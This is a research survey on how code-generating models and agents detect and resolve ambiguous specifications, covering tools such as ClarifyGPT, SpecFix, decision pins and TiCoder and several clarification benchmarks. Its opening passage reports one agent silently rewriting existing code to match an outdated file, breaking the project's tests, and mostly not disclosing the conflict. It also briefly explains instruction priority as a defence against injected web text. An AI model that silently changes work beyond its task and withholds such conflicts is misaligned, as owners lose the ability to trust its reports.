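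The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, both recent when the study appeared in October 2026. Of their 720 choices, 90.1% followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. The agents differed more in what they disclosed. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final message in 79 of 80 runs, though it mostly followed the file, while Codex CLI mentioned it in 2 of 80. Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

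Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's own settings telling the agents that existing code takes precedence over documentation and that they should report any inconsistency. With this instruction, 91.4% of choices followed the code, both agents reported conflicts in every run, and the rewriting stopped.

Their explanation is that the agent software gives the model the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The results are consistent with this, but the added sentence is a weak test of it, because a clear statement of which source takes priority would probably work whatever caused the original preference. Presenting the same instruction file as tool output would be a better test. The explanation also doesn't account for two kinds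 of choice, how to store amounts of money and how to handle configuration, in which Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

Given what the agent could see, following the file wasn't clearly a mistake. Xu and Wu knew the file was outdated because they had made it so, but a team could also write "use print" to announce a change not yet made in the code. An agent that has only the files can't distinguish the two cases. Claude Code's message at least lets the project's owner decide which one applies, while in 60 of its 80 runs Codex CLI followed the file, left the old code unchanged and didn't report the conflict.

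## Experiments that sample many programs from one unclear specification

Sampling ten programs for the refund rule may reveal that the rule doesn't specify the starting day, which a single program can't show. If six programs count from purchase and four from delivery, the model evidently produces more than one interpretation of the rule, and somebody should ask the owner which is right. Several tools use this method. It works well when the programs differ, but it misses the ambiguity when a model writes the same wrong program every time, which happens often.

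### Grouping programs by what they do

Researchers call the method semantic clustering. It has four steps:

1. Give the model the same specification k times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
2. Run the k programs on a shared set of inputs.
3. Put programs in the same group if they return the same output for every input.
4. Treat one group as a sign that the specification is clear, and several groups as a sign that it isn't.

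The grouping ignores how the code looks, so two programs that use different methods can fall into the same group. The grouping also depends on the test inputs. The slow order of 1 March separates the two readings of the refund rule, but if every test order arrived on the day of purchase, all ten programs would fall into one group and the rule would look clear.

A common measure of disagreement is semantic entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of programs in each group, it is

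H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when all ten programs fall into one group, 0.33 when they split nine to one, and 0.67 when they split six to four. A positive entropy doesn't prove that the specification is unclear, because a coding mistake can also put a program in its own group. For example, the rule may plainly include day 14, but one of the ten programs may mistakenly test for fewer than 14 days.

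### Asking the user or rewriting the text

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses the groups to decide when a model should ask a question. A model writes some test inputs, and software makes many more by changing them slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating part of a string. If all the sampled programs agree on these inputs, ClarifyGPT returns one of them without asking a question. If they disagree, it gives the model one program from each group and prompts it to identify the differences and write questions about them. ClarifyGPT then adds the user's answers to the end of the specification, and the model writes the final program from that.

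For a request to sort a list, ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, which asks questions about every request, asked five, including which programming language to use.

Mu and colleagues tried the method on 427 short Python exercises from MBPP, and GPT-4 wrote programs that behaved differently from one another on 140 of them. Ten people answered the resulting questions, with three people per exercise. GPT-4 solved 81% of all the exercises with their answers, up from 71% without them. On a stricter version of the tests, the figure rose from 52% to 60%.

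The participants hadn't written the exercises, so the researchers gave them the test cases to show the intended behavior. The participants' answers could therefore reveal information about the tests that later scored the programs. The stricter version has about 100 test cases per exercise instead of three, so the improvement there suggests that leaked test cases do not fully explain the gains. Worked examples in the prompts also made a large difference. In trials with simulated users, GPT-4's average over four sets of tests rose from 68.0% to 75.8% with three examples in each prompt, but only to 68.6% with none.

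*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a tool that tries to clarify a specification without asking the user. It relies mainly on examples of inputs and outputs already in the specification. SpecFix samples 20 programs, groups them by behaviour and checks each group against the examples. It picks the largest group that satisfies them all and asks the model for the smallest change to the text that would favour this group's behaviour over the others. If no group satisfies all the examples, the model first repairs a program from the largest group until it does. SpecFix keeps the new wording only if newly sampled programs agree better both with each other and with the examples.

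SpecFix, tested with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, changed 24% of the specifications in two benchmarks and raised the overall share of correct programs by 4.3 percentage points. Specifications repaired by one model usually helped the other two as well, which suggests that the problem was partly in the text and not just in how one model interpreted it.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples rather than the grouping. In a test with GPT-4o on HumanEval, the success rate improved by 0.9% from reducing disagreement alone, 4.2% from matching the examples alone, and 6.8% from doing both.

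Jia and colleagues describe a case that helps to explain this. The task was to delete "repeating" connections from a graph, a network of points joined by lines. As with "remove duplicates", this could mean deleting every connection that occurs more than once or deleting only the extra copies. DeepSeek-V3 deleted only the extra copies in all 20 samples, although an example in the specification showed the other behaviour. ClarifyGPT would have put all 20 programs in one group and asked no questions. SpecFix detected the conflict with the example and added a sentence telling the model to keep only connections that appear exactly once.

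If a specification has no examples, SpecFix resolves disagreements between programs by choosing the most common reading, which may be wrong. Another task asked for a program to swap the case of all letters and replace all vowels. DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of only the consonants in 90% of its programs, and the other 10% did what the author wanted. Without the example in that task, SpecFix would have written the model's assumption into the specification, where the author could have seen it but wouldn't have accepted it.

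### When all the samples share a wrong answer

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, published in July 2026, Richter and Papadakis tested the assumption behind these tools. They gave three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, tasks from MBPP, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, a harder set of contest problems. The models also received versions of the tasks that Papadakis and other colleagues had deliberately made unclear for earlier studies. MBPP has three such versions, in which every description is ambiguous, lacks a requirement or contradicts itself.

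One original MBPP task, number 294, asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. In the list 3, "seven", 8.5, 6, the largest number is 8.5 and the largest whole number is 6. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs returned the largest number in every trial, but the benchmark's tests require the largest whole number. The description allows either reading, but a user who saw ten programs that all did the same thing would have no reason to suspect that it was ambiguous.

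Richter and Papadakis call semantic collapse "benign" if the behaviour all the samples share is the intended one, and "detrimental" if it isn't. Nobody can tell the two apart from the samples alone. In the experiments, a task counts as detrimental collapse if ten programs behave alike on the benchmark's test inputs and none passes the tests. The software samples one program at a time and stops when one behaves differently, because a single exception rules out collapse.

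Unclear descriptions did make the programs more varied on average, as earlier researchers had assumed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance that two random programs would behave differently on a random test input rose by a factor of 2.8. But all ten programs still behaved alike on 50% to 73% of the unclear MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of unclarity.

Detrimental collapse affected about 3% or more of the original HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of the MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. It affected 23% to 55% of the tasks in the deliberately unclear versions of MBPP.

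To see what this means for tools like ClarifyGPT, Richter and Papadakis had GPT-4.1-mini hold conversations with a simulated user, a language model that knew the intended behaviour. GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed, and the conversation ended when they agreed. These are the results for that model, in per cent:

| Unclear version | Detrimental collapse, original text | Detrimental collapse, unclear text | Solved, unclear text | Solved after questions | Solved, original text |
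|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 11 | 23 | 36 | 51 | 76 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 11 | 32 | 33 | 51 | 76 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11 | 50 | 11 | 14 | 76 |
| HumanEval | 3 | 11 | 71 | 83 | 84 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32 | 32 | 25 | 26 | 28 |

On HumanEval, the questions recovered almost all the performance lost to the unclear text. HumanEval's descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which also helped SpecFix. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, a gap of about 25 points remained. Much of that gap comes from the 23% of tasks where the first ten programs all gave the same wrong answer, so the model generated no questions.

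Other questions did not address the relevant ambiguity, because the model generates them from differences between its own programs. Suppose ten programs for the mixed list all return the largest number, but some return nothing for an empty list and others stop with an error. The model will generate a question about the empty list. Once the user answers it, the programs no longer differ, so the conversation ends without anyone mentioning whole numbers.

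More of the ambiguous MBPP tasks were solved by the end of these conversations, but detrimental collapse also rose, from 23% at the start to 49% at the end. This is because a conversation ended only when the programs agreed, so every task still wrong at the end counted as detrimental collapse. The questions removed disagreement faster than errors, but there is no sign that they did harm overall.

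These results also slightly overstate how well the method works, because the grouping used inputs from the benchmark's own tests, which an ordinary user doesn't have. When Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs ran on 1,000 generated inputs per task instead, detrimental collapse rose by up to 14% on most of the unclear benchmarks, though it roughly halved on LiveCodeBench. Generated inputs can fail to reveal a difference for the same reason that the model missed it. For example, a list without decimals won't distinguish a program that returns the largest number from one that returns the largest whole number.

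### How much ten agreeing samples prove

Suppose that a model would behave differently from the programs seen so far with probability ε each time it writes a new one. The chance that k independent samples all miss the other behaviour is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep that chance at or below δ, one needs

k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε), rounded up.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. To rule out other behaviours with a combined chance above 1%, k must be log(0.05) / log(0.99), which is about 300. Working backwards from k gives the largest chance that agreement still leaves open:

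| Samples that all agree | Other behaviour could still have a chance of up to |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

So if ten programs for the refund rule all count from purchase, the model might still write programs that count from delivery a quarter of the time. Taking 25 samples instead of ten helped a little, lowering GPT-4.1-mini's detrimental collapse from 11.1% to 8.5% on MBPP and from 32.4% to 26.4% on LiveCodeBench, and more randomness also lowered it slightly. But Richter and Papadakis estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MBPP's 378 tasks costs about $13 with ten samples each and over $391 with 300, and few people would pay 300 times the price of one program to check whether a request was clear.

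The formula also describes only what the model is likely to write, which may leave out what the specification's author meant. If a model never writes a program that returns the largest whole number, then ε is zero for that reading, and even a million samples will show no disagreement over it.

### Misreading, inability or an arbitrary test

When ten programs for the same task agree with each other but fail the tests, the model has not necessarily invented a meaning. It may have understood the task but been unable to solve it. For the original benchmarks, nobody first established that the descriptions allowed several behaviours.

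Misreading probably doesn't cause most of the failures on LiveCodeBench. If it did, making the descriptions less clear should have caused more of them, but the rate of detrimental collapse stayed almost unchanged, at 0.92 to 1.00 times the original. On MBPP, where the exercises are easy, unclear text multiplied the rate by 1.45 to 5.53, so the wording clearly matters there. The 32% for LiveCodeBench, the most striking number in the study, is therefore its weakest evidence about unclear specifications.

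On MBPP, "detrimental" means that the programs disagree with the benchmark's tests, and a test may enforce one of several reasonable readings. Many careful programmers would also return 8.5 for the mixed list. Richter and Papadakis list a dozen original MBPP tasks that they found ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, so some of the 10% to 16% reflects faults in the benchmark. The rate therefore measures mismatch between the model's reading and the author's rather than careless reading. Such mismatches still matter to users, because a real author can also have an unusual intention and forget to state it.

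The same caution applies to the contradictory tasks. As with the contradictory grammars in the signature study, no program can satisfy the whole text, and the tests check for the behavior in the original description. A model that resolves the contradiction the other way hasn't misread the text, though it should have mentioned the conflict.

However, the rates leave out every benign collapse, and some of those are silent assumptions too. If a description omits a requirement and all ten programs happen to meet it, the model has guessed correctly or remembered the exercise from training. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that even a defensible choice can do harm when people ought to debate the meaning themselves. One of their examples is a school district in Iowa that used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts", a term in a new state law.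 That case had no hidden correct answer, so ten identical verdicts would have been no more reassuring than one.

All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones would presumably solve more of the contest problems. It is less clear that they would do better on the mixed list, because greater ability alone isn't enough to determine that the author wanted a whole number.

### Comparing answers to a different problem

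If a model repeats its mistakes on the same question, a different question with a related answer might expose them. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, developed this idea into a method. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The model rewrites the task as a related one that needs a different algorithm, usually by exchanging an input with the output.
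2. It writes many programs for each task (30 in the experiments).
3. Software checks on test inputs which programs for the original task fit which programs for the new one.
4. The tool selects a program from the largest set of matching pairs, or none if nothing matches.

For a program that should square a number, the reversed task is to list every number whose square is a given value, so for 9 the answer is 3 and −3. A faulty program that doubles its input instead turns 3 into 6, but a correct reverse program given 6 doesn't list 3, so the two don't match. The faulty program could match a reverse program only if the model had made the corresponding mistake in the reversed task.

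The benefit is clearest when the most common answer is wrong. On one contest problem, only 7% of GPT-4o's programs were correct, while 23% shared the same faulty behaviour because they failed to advance a counter. Two random samples are both correct with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 and share that fault with probability 0.23 × 0.23 = 0.0529, so they are more than ten times as likely to agree on the error. Suppose that in the transformed task the correct answer still has a 7% chance, but the mistake that would match the faulty program has only a 1% chance. A sample from each task would then match on the correct behaviour with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049 and on the faulty one with probability 0.23 × 0.01 = 0.0023, so agreement favours the correct program. Dai and colleagues prove that a suitable transformation improves on voting whenever the model's errors are uneven in roughly this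 way, though the proof relies on a simplified picture of how models make mistakes.

Matching is harder for this problem because some inputs have several acceptable answers. The tool therefore also requests a program that lists all the acceptable answers, checks that program against a reversed one, and uses the list to pick out the 7% of sampled programs that are correct.

Dai and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 LiveCodeBench problems. A program with a match was about 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that had passed the best of the simpler checks. When the tool chose a program, it was right 7 points more often than a method that chooses only if at least half of the samples agree. The tool used 4.9 times as many tokens as simple voting.

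In about two thirds of its failures, the tool selected nothing although a correct program was available, mostly because the model couldn't solve the transformed task. Some of the rewrites also lost information. In one, "the maximum value at any time" became "the maximum value", which the model interpreted as the value at the end. Most of the wrong selections occurred because the test inputs covered too little or because the solutions to the original and reversed tasks contained the same error, often because the model had reused the original solution inside the reversed one.

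Triangulation handles a model's inability to solve a task better than it handles an unclear description. Dai and colleagues assume that each description is unambiguous, although it may leave unimportant details open. For the refund rule, a reversed task might be to list all the cancellation dates on which a given order earns a refund. A model that counts from delivery in one task would probably do the same in the other, and the two programs would match. Triangulation can expose an error that disappears when the algorithm changes, but it probably wouldn't expose an unstated assumption about what the words mean.

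### Comparing formal versions with a solver

The tools described so far compare programs on a limited set of inputs. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, avoid this limit by formalising the specification repeatedly and using a solver to compare the results. They tested their system for medical devices, VeriMed, on 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed.

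Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement into logic five times. For every pair of translations, the solver searched for a state of the machine that one permits and the other forbids. The solver reports such a state if one exists. Otherwise, the two translations mean the same thing for every possible value.

Twelve of the 64 requirements (18.8%) produced more than one meaning. For example, the temperature of the dialysis fluid must be "within 33 to 40°C", and the translations differed on whether exactly 33 and exactly 40 are allowed. Two other requirements limit air in the blood to 0.2 mL for flows of 0 to 200 mL a minute and 0.3 mL for flows of 200 to 400. The text doesn't specify which limit applies at exactly 200. The solver reported each difference as a specific state, which a person could turn directly into a decision pin.

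VeriMed, however, has the model rewrite the requirement until all five translations agree before a person reviews the new text. All twelve requirements converged, but the rewriting changed the meaning of at least one. The original says that a pump delivers an anti-clotting drug "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version adds the conditions that the patient is connected and that delivery is active, and it says "at exactly the set rate", with no volume option. A reviewer told only that the ambiguity has gone could easily miss this omission.

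The 18.8% figure is rough. Even when all five translations of a requirement agree, the model could still produce a different reading up to 45% of the time, so some unclear requirements were probably missed. The fixed list of 85 variables also limits which readings the model can express, and the logic can't properly represent the order of events. Some of the twelve requirements counted as unclear may instead reflect translation mistakes. The counts are also puzzling, because one requirement is listed with 14 distinct meanings from what the paper describes as five translations.

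Another experiment by Hall and Eiers confirms that a specification can be consistent and still be wrong. They altered each of the 64 requirements in turn, for example by reversing what the machine must do when the fluid is too cold. All 64 altered sets were consistent. The solver found 63 of the changes, but only by comparing the altered requirement with the original, which someone who has only the altered version can't do.

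### Reading uncertainty inside the model

A model that gives the same answer ten times may still contain signs of uncertainty. *What Is a Clarification?* and other work from 2026 look for such signs outside the finished answers.

In the master's thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Thomas Klassert trained small classifiers to predict whether a program would pass its tests. The classifiers used hidden states, the numbers that a network computes as it writes each piece of text. Given one correct and one incorrect LiveCodeBench program, the best classifier ranked the correct one higher about 90% of the time. For programs known to be wrong, another version included a faulty line among the three it rated most likely to be faulty 81% of the time. Predictions were less reliable for code like that in real software projects.

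This approach needs only one sample, so in principle it could work where all the samples agree. But Klassert's classifiers are trained to predict test results, not to detect unclear specifications. It is unknown whether they would flag the mixed list example, where the model writes a competent program for a reading that the tests reject.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) treats ambiguity as partly dependent on the model answering the question. It describes an earlier method that compares a model's uncertainty about each next word before and after the model rewrites the question more clearly. A large drop in uncertainty suggests that the original question was ambiguous for that model. Another method asks the model for several clarified versions of a question and gets an answer to each. This might partly avoid collapse, because a model asked for different versions of the refund rule could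 mention delivery even if it always writes programs that count from purchase.

Some evidence suggests that language models can detect ambiguity without pointing it out. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which studies questions in ordinary language, found that models that recognised a question as ambiguous when analysing it rarely asked for clarification when answering it. They asked even less often when given retrieved documents, whether or not the question was ambiguous. If code models behave the same way, a model that writes ten identical programs may still be able to produce the other reading of the specification, but requesting a program is a poor way to elicit it.

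## Experiments in bringing assumptions into the open

Users can ask a model for its assumptions directly instead of inferring them from its code. The model can ask questions before it writes the code, list its choices afterwards, or show the user an input on which two readings of the specification give different results. All three methods depend on someone, usually the model, noticing that the specification leaves a question open.

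### Decision pins

Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, introduced the decision pin and tested it on small Python functions. One example is a request for a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius. The request doesn't mention negative radii, so one reasonable program reports an error for a radius of −2, while another applies the usual formula and returns −33.51.

Mitsui's method handles the question like this:

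1. A model lists the points that the specification leaves open, such as the treatment of a negative radius.
2. For each point, the model writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only there, and proposes an input. Software runs both programs and rejects the input if they give the same result.
3. A person looks at the input and the two results, and chooses one.
4. The system stores the open point, the input and the chosen result as a pin.
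5. The pin goes into the prompt for the real program. Software then runs that program on the same input and compares the result with the pin.

The second step is what distinguishes a pin from an ordinary example:

| Input | Program that rejects negative radii | Program that applies the formula |
|---|---|---|
| `volume_sphere(3.5)` | 179.59 | 179.59 |
| `volume_sphere(-2)` | Error | −33.51 |

Someone who writes an example for the request will probably choose a positive radius, which leaves the question open. Models make the same mistake even after identifying the right question. For a function that finds the smallest number in a list, one open question is whether the function may reorder the list. A model will propose the list 3, 1, 2 as a test, but the function returns 1 either way, so the test has to check the list afterwards.

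If the person chooses the error, the pin consists of "treatment of a negative radius", `volume_sphere(-2)` and "error". The pin exists before the real program, so it can't just record that program's behavior, as tests written afterwards often do.

### Tests and reviews that miss the choice

Mitsui built 40 tasks from MBPP exercises. Each task deliberately leaves one point open and has two reference programs that resolve it differently. Claude Sonnet 5 drafted 125 candidates, and automatic checks and reviews eliminated 85 of them. With two reference programs, software can determine whether a test or an input reaches the open point without a model's judgment.

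Three models wrote 600 test suites for these tasks. In 42.7% of the suites, no test separated the two reference programs, so a program that followed either reading could pass. The share ranged from 31.0% to 49.5% across models. The remaining suites aren't necessarily better for the user, because a test that separates the readings also enforces the one the model chose.

Reviewing the finished work hardly helped. Mitsui gave a model the specification, tests and program for ten tasks, each with a planted open point, and asked where the program might depart from what the user intended. Only 4 of 30 reviews named the open point. When the model reviewed the requirement instead, all 30 reviews named it, but they listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of the points concerned the planted one. The perfect score also slightly overstates how well these reviews work, because a model had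 drafted the open points and so they were of a kind that models can recognise.

### How well the pins worked

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each produced an input that separated the two reference programs for 37 of the 40 tasks (92.5%). Without the throwaway programs, they did so for between 77.5% and 90% of tasks. Using throwaway programs added six successful tasks for one model but only one for the other.

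Mitsui excluded some of these inputs as unusable, leaving 34 pins (85%) for Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 (90%) for GPT-5.5. One excluded input was meant to test whether a function counts digits from zero or from one. The two reference programs did behave differently on it, but only because one of them had an unrelated bug. Running two programs can therefore show that they differ without confirming that the intended difference is the reason.

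Mitsui then used the pins to classify 703 programs that the models had written without seeing them. The pins agreed with the benchmark's own test input on 96% of programs for one model and 97% for the other. Each method relies on a single input, so both could be wrong about a program even when they agree. Mitsui read the code of the 24 programs on which the two methods disagreed. The pin was wrong about ten, the benchmark about another ten, and both about the last four. Those four crashed by accident on a negative number, and the pin counted the crash as a deliberate error. The sphere pin has the same weakness, since a program that crashes on −2 for an unrelated reason would pass.

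Pins worked no better as instructions than well-written prose. Mitsui tested them on the 21 cases in which a model's default went against the recorded decision. All 210 programs generated with a pin gave the required result on the pinned input, unsurprisingly, since the prompt contained that input and its answer. On other inputs, pins did at least as well as a general prose rule in all 38 comparisons. But a prose rule that stated exactly which inputs it covered matched the pin in all 19 comparisons that included such a rule. Mitsui had decided in advance that pins would have to beat prose on both models, and reports that they did not.

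### Rules whose scope the model decides

Every departure from a general prose rule came from the model's own decision about what the rule covered. One rule required an error for invalid input, including negative values and "type violations". When a function that compares patterns received one list of two items and another of three, three of five programs returned "false" instead of an error, because the model had decided that a mismatch in length was not invalid input.

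The same rule could also be applied too broadly. A function for octagonal numbers computes n(3n − 2), and a recorded decision required it to preserve the type of number it receives, so 3.5 should give 29.75. With only this type-preservation rule in the prompt, both models wrote programs that did so. With all twelve of Mitsui's rules in the prompt, both wrote programs that rejected 3.5, because they treated a decimal as a type violation. Removing the rule about invalid input restored the right answer, while removing any one of the other ten did not.

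So a rule written to settle one question left another open, and the models settled it silently. When Mitsui asked each model which existing rules conflicted with the one about number types, neither named the right rule in five attempts. Running the function on 3.5 exposed the problem at once. This is a good argument for keeping decisions in a form software can run, but it rests on a single pair of rules. Mitsui tried to create more such conflicts and mostly failed, affecting at most 3 of 51 cases in any trial.

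The study has other limits. One independent researcher ran it with two models and 40 small, unrelated functions. Mitsui discloses repairing five reference programs and changing how the scoring compares errors after seeing early results. The plan is for a system to look up old pins so that nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the experiments didn't test whether it could recognise a question that recurs in a different function.

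### TiCoder and sampled programs

TiCoder, an earlier system from Microsoft Research, also asks people about concrete results, but it finds them by comparing programs that the model happens to write. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, had OpenAI's Codex write 100 programs and 50 tests for each task. TiCoder runs the tests on the programs, picks the most informative test and asks the user whether it is right. It discards the programs that fail the test if the user says yes, those that pass if the user says no, and none if the user answers "undefined".

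The most informative test is the one that splits the programs most evenly. If P programs pass a test and F fail it, its score is

s = min(P, F) / max(P, F).

Suppose six of ten refund programs count days from purchase and four count from delivery. A test that checks for a refund on the order of 1 March scores 4/6, or 0.67. A test with an order delivered on the day of purchase scores 0, because all ten programs give the same result.

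With TiCoder, the share of correct programs on MBPP rose from 48% to 71% after one question and 86% after five. Choosing tests at random gave only 72% after five questions, so how the tests are ranked matters a lot. The user's answers don't account for all of the gain from the first question, since CodeT, which ranks programs with generated tests and asks the user nothing, reached 64%. On HumanEval, CodeT reached 59%, slightly better than TiCoder's 55% with one question.

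The "user" in these trials was the benchmark's reference program, whose answers are always correct. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder with 15 people from industry and academia, who had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. They chose correctly 40% of the time with a plain list and 84% of the time when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. When they supplied the expected output themselves, the success rate was 64%, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the plain list.

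Some people supplied wrong outputs. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the correct answer, 0, suggested to them accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out themselves answered 3. When someone supplies a wrong output like this, TiCoder discards every correct program. A decision pin also lets people choose between finished results, which is probably easier than supplying one. But a mistaken choice could do more damage, since the pin would remain as an instruction and a check for later work.

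TiCoder works only if the sampled programs behave differently. If they all behave alike, which is called semantic collapse, no test can distinguish them. Mitsui's method avoids this by asking for two programs that differ on a named point, although the model still has to name that point. Mitsui didn't run TiCoder on the 40 tasks, so it is unknown how much this advantage matters in practice. TiCoder also returns the tests the user approved, but without a record of which question each one settled.

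### Whether agents ask enough

Both methods generate questions by design. Without them, coding agents may not ask any. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes Claude Code as asking clarifying questions only sporadically.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents ask questions when clearly instructed to. They based 100 tasks on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can question a client simulated by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the full requirements. The same model, acting separately as a supervisor, checks the client's replies before the agent receives them.

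When the agent decides it has asked enough, the researchers start two separate runs from the same conversation. In one run, the agent builds the software, which must pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about individual requirements, or "requirement units" (512 in total, about five per task). The runs are separate so that the agent can't get hints about what to build from these questions.

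Of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions. The lowest pass rate was 39%, and the lowest question score was 71.8%. Pass rates are lower than question scores partly because one failed requirement fails the whole task. GPT-6 Astra's software met 88.5% of the individual requirements.

For two of the weaker models, Li and colleagues also varied how much the agent could learn before it started coding. These are the percentages of tasks passed:

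| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Full requirements from the start | Questions during coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 | 13 |

Asking questions before coding clearly helped, but the first column shows a larger benefit than questions about business rules alone would give. The acceptance tests require the software to take input and return output in a particular form, and agents learn some of those details from the client. Without those details, an agent could understand the client's business perfectly and still fail the tests.

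The share of requirements that agents failed to draw out is better evidence that they don't ask enough. When the agents stopped asking, the client had fully disclosed, on average, only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the original request, depending on the model. The models also misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

Asking questions during coding worked surprisingly poorly, since an agent might be expected to discover more open questions as it works. Li and colleagues suggest that new answers get mixed up with assumptions already in the code. Question scores also fell, which fits this explanation, but the experiment covered only two models, and stronger ones might do better.

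The simulated client is idealised. It answers every question, never loses patience and has a reviewer to catch its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra helped extract the requirements and write the tests, which could have favoured it in the comparison.

### Asking about deliberate gaps

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses smaller problems with known gaps. Two doctoral students deleted information from 419 LiveCodeBench problems, leaving one to three gaps in each, and listed a question that would resolve each gap. One altered problem requires "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. The model has up to six rounds, and in each it must either ask one question or write the program. If its question matches one on the list, it receives the answer; otherwise it is told that there is no ambiguity on that point.

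The main score, the Turn-discounted Key Question Rate (TKQR), rewards models for asking the listed questions early. A useful question in round i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, and the total is divided by the best possible total for that number of rounds. If a problem has one gap and the model asks about it in the second round, after a useless question, it scores 1/log₂3, or 0.63. As defined, the measure doesn't penalise stopping too soon, since a model that asks about one of two gaps in the first round and then stops scores 1. A companion measure, Optimal Round Adherence (ORA), compares the number of rounds used with the number needed.

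DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest, with only 0.30 for TKQR and 0.50 for ORA. The problems had 1.65 gaps on average, but GPT-5 asked only 0.70 questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, or 0.24 when it could reason at length first. On problems with two gaps, no model found both more than 8% of the time. Even when it could ask questions, every model's solve rate was 8 to 20 percentage points lower on these problems than on the complete versions.

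Models asked about some kinds of gap much more often than others. Three of them always asked about missing numerical precision, such as the number of decimal places, but no model asked about more than 12.5% of missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. The question of decimal places applies to almost any numerical output, while noticing a missing tie-break rule requires considering that a tie could occur.

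One failure that Fang and colleagues attribute to a gap in the specification looks like an ordinary bug. The problem describes a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0, and the students deleted a sentence saying that the stack never runs out. The model's program started with an empty stack and crashed. The text still said there were 100 cards, so the program contradicted the specification and no clarifying question was necessary.

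ClarifyCodeBench's low scores don't describe current agents, because all six models it tested are from 2025 or earlier and SWE-Clar's models asked far more useful questions. SWE-Clar also told its agents to look for missing details, while ClarifyCodeBench left its models to decide whether there was anything to ask. In both benchmarks, models tended to stop before they had found everything.

### Whether a model's list of assumptions is complete

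A model may fail to ask about a gap because it hasn't noticed it or because it can't phrase a good question. *IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities using 660 gaps in descriptions of research methods. Researchers had run into 163 of these when trying to reproduce published work, and Ma and colleagues created the other 497, each by altering one detail in a complete description.

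On the real gaps, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of 13 models, asked for the right information in 13.6% of cases when it had only the description. When the researchers told it what the gap was, it did so in 80.6% of cases, which suggests that noticing a gap is harder for the model than asking about it.

The main score for finding gaps is even lower, at 9.6%, but it also requires the model to put the gap into the right two categories. When GPT-5.6 Sol only had to describe the gap, it found the right one 40.5% of the time. With the categories included, it named a different gap in 66.3% of cases and a neighbouring one in 17.8%. Each answer could name only one gap, so a model that noticed several had to guess which one the researchers had in mind. Ma and colleagues reduced this problem by checking that each description had a single main gap. Human readers did better than the models on a matched sample.

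Some real gaps may be impossible to find from the text alone. In one example, a description gave a formula for how strongly parts of a network attend to each other, but omitted a step in which the original method shrinks negative values. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the description complete. The formula works as written, so only a reader who knew the original method would suspect that something was missing. The shop owner's rule could be incomplete in the same way if, for example, the owner forgot to mention a special policy for sale items.

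Omitting one detail from a description can be enough to make a model write the wrong program. In a test with 20 altered descriptions, 70% of the programs generated without clarification ran, but only 30% implemented the intended detail. Supplying the clarification raised these figures to 95% and 90%.

Listing the assumptions after writing the code might be easier, because the code shows which choices the model made. Wu's AssumptionMiner does this by having the model list every decision in its program that the prompt didn't require, with a realistic alternative to each, and links every assumption to the lines it affects. The user can then change an assumption and have the model rewrite only those lines. For a login system, the list might include the use of MD5, an outdated way to protect stored passwords. Testing whether users can log in wouldn't detect that problem.

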